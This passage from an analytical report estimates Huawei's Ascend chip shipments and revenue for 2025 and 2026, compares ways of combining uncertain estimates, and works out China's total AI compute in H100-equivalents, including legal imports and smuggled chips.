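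Even so, the true selling price could have been higher. Huawei runs its own data centres, and chips installed there may bring in no sales revenue. If it kept a quarter of the 812,000, it sold 609,000 at an average of $12,300. Customers can also pay in a later year than they receive the chips. In both cases IDC's count would be right, but the price calculated from it would be too low. IDC may also have counted too many chips. At the H20's price, the revenue would correspond to about 660,000 chips, a fifth fewer than IDC's count.

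The 2026 figures are harder to reconcile. Revenue of $12 billion for 1.5 million chips works out at $8,000 each, 13% less than in 2025, although Huawei raised its prices in 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a card with the 950DT. The price had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, so it was already between $25,000 and $31,000 in July, above the $20,000 or so that Epoch AI had assumed.

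At the September price, the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in $11.9 billion, leaving almost no revenue for the other 1.18 million chips. Even at $20,000 each, they would bring in $6.4 billion, and the other chips would have to sell for less than $5,000 each. The revenue makes much more sense if few 950DTs reach paying customers this year, because the others would then sell for about $10,200 on average, slightly more than the 2025 average.

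This agrees with reports that Chinese HBM production was still very small in the autumn. The check is not conclusive, because the $12 billion was a forecast based on orders that customers placed before the latest price rises, so Huawei may simply earn more than it expected.

### Is 1.5 million right for 2026?

By IDC's count, Huawei shipped about 500,000 chips in the second half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. The first-half 2026 count is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. The table shows the full-year total at different rates of second-half growth.

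| Growth on the first half of 2026 | Chips in the second half | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14%, as in the previous half-year | 650,000 | 1.2 million |
| 40% | 800,000 | 1.4 million |
| 62% | 928,000 | 1.5 million |

Shipments could jump sharply in the second half, since Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei planned full-scale shipments of the 950PR for that period. The 910C can't add much to the increase if Huawei has used most of its stockpiled parts. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in late August that none were left to buy. If Huawei had shipped all 430,000 910C chips by June, it shipped only about 140,000 950PRs in the first half and would need to ship 610,000 in the second to meet its target.

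DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), from April, forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136% more than the year before. Huawei's share is put at more than half, or at least 1.06 million chips. This points to a somewhat lower Huawei total than Epoch AI's 1.5 million, which would be 71% of the DIGITIMES total, but doesn't rule it out.

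The two forecasts probably cover different sets of chips. Growth of 136% implies that Chinese vendors shipped 900,000 high-end accelerators in 2025, but IDC counted 1.65 million accelerators of all kinds. If DIGITIMES excluded weaker chips such as the 910B, its figure for Huawei would be lower than Epoch AI's. Together, the revenue, the half-year count and this forecast make 1.2 to 1.4 million chips seem more likely than Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million, which would then be 7% to 25% too high.

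The companies' own claims are less helpful. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu claimed in September that Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in Chinese sales. Huawei acknowledged in its press release, however, that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Huang had said earlier in the year that Nvidia's share in China had dropped to zero. IDC's first-half counts, which TechNode reported, contradict both claims. Xu's claim may have become true by the third quarter, and Huang may have meant only new sales of Nvidia's best chips. But Xu was promoting Huawei's products and Huang was arguing against export controls, so an outside count is better evidence than either.

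### Blending two estimates of one quantity

When analysts can't count any source directly, they can estimate the same quantity from two separate bodies of evidence. They express each estimate as a range, check that the ranges overlap, and combine them. Epoch AI did this for smuggled chips, basing one estimate on chips that went missing abroad and the other on chips on sale in China.

The answer depends on the rule for combining the estimates. The next table applies three rules to Epoch AI's two estimates, which have medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. The first and last rows use a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) for each estimate and weight the two equally.

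| Rule | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the two estimates at random for each draw | 610,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
| Average a draw from each (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Treat them as independent measurements | 610,000 | 270,000 to 1.3 million |

Choosing between the two estimates at random suits a case where one of the methods may be wrong, and it gives the widest range. Averaging narrows the range because a high draw from one estimate can offset a low draw from the other. It also raises the median, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because very high values pull an average up more than very low values pull it down, so the combined median is closer to the higher estimate even though Epoch AI gave the lower one more weight. Since the two estimates share some cases, the wider range of 200,000 to 1.9 million probably reflects the uncertainty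 better.

Combining forecasts would have helped in June 2025, but only by taking the median. The three published forecasts of Huawei's output that year were 200,000, 700,000 and just over 800,000 chips. Their median, 700,000, is 14% below IDC's later count, while their mean, about 570,000, is 30% below it. The median is not affected by how far off the worst estimate is, so it is the safer choice when one forecaster gives an unexplained number.

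### A worked estimate for China

The inputs below give an estimate of the AI compute physically in China at the end of 2025. Legal imports and their range come from ChinaTalk. The Huawei figures come from You and colleagues, at 180,000 H100e for 2024 and 530,000 for 2025. The smuggling row uses Epoch AI's range, which may be too narrow. The range for other Chinese designers is a judgement. ChinaTalk's count for them comes to about 200,000 H100e in all, but the 840,000 cards that IDC counted in 2025 would alone provide about 290,000 H100e if they matched the 910B.

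The last two columns show the national total with that input at each end of its range and the others at their central values.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Total at low end | Total at high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.97 million | 2.14 million |
| Huawei | 710,000 | 610,000 to 810,000 | 1.93 million | 2.13 million |
| Other Chinese designers | 200,000 | 100,000 to 400,000 | 1.93 million | 2.23 million |
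| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.66 million | 2.97 million |
| Total | 2.03 million | | | |

Moving the smuggling estimate from its low end to its high end changes the total by 1.3 million H100e, about twice as much as the other three inputs combined. Adding up all the low ends and all the high ends would give a range of 1.4 to 3.4 million, but four independent errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. Allowing for that, the 90% range is about 1.6 to 3.0 million, with a median of 2.1 million. China would then have about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

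Better information about chip factories would hardly narrow this range. If Huawei published its exact output, the range would still be about 1.4 million H100e wide, whereas an exact count of smuggled chips would shrink it to about 400,000. The most important number in the estimate is therefore Epoch AI's guess about what share of smuggling becomes public.

The total leaves out capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of that capacity would raise the median to 3.1 million, but this estimate is nearly as uncertain as the one for smuggling.

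Extending the estimate to the end of 2026 requires four more inputs, all less certain. Huawei adds about 750,000 H100e if it ships 1.3 million chips. TechNode's shares for Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon total 19% of a half-year market of about 2 million accelerators, or 380,000. Assuming some growth and chips as fast as a 910B, such vendors add about 300,000 H100e over a full year. Legal imports add perhaps 200,000, half from H200s and half from weaker chips. Nobody has published an estimate of smuggling in 2026, so the calculation uses Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 480,000, with a range of 190,000 to 1.3 million.

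The result is about 3.8 million H100e at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of roughly 3.0 to 5.5 million. The range assumes that if analysts have underestimated past smuggling, they have underestimated this year's too. The total may count some chips twice, because IDC's figure for Nvidia's shipments could include smuggled ones.

China's official total is a partial check on this estimate. With three-quarters of the 2026 additions, the stock would be about 3.3 million H100e at the end of September. If four-fifths of that was running, as Epoch AI estimated for the world's compute, the installed total would be 2.7 million, close to the official figure of 2.62 million. Without the smuggled chips, the estimate falls to about 1.85 million, far below the official total. Either the official total includes many smuggled chips, or Chinese companies made or legally imported more chips than this estimate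 assumes.

The wide range matters less for China's share of the world total. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add 23 million in 2026. On those figures, China's share is below 9% at the median and about 12% at the top of the range, before counting 2026 additions from Google, Amazon and AMD.
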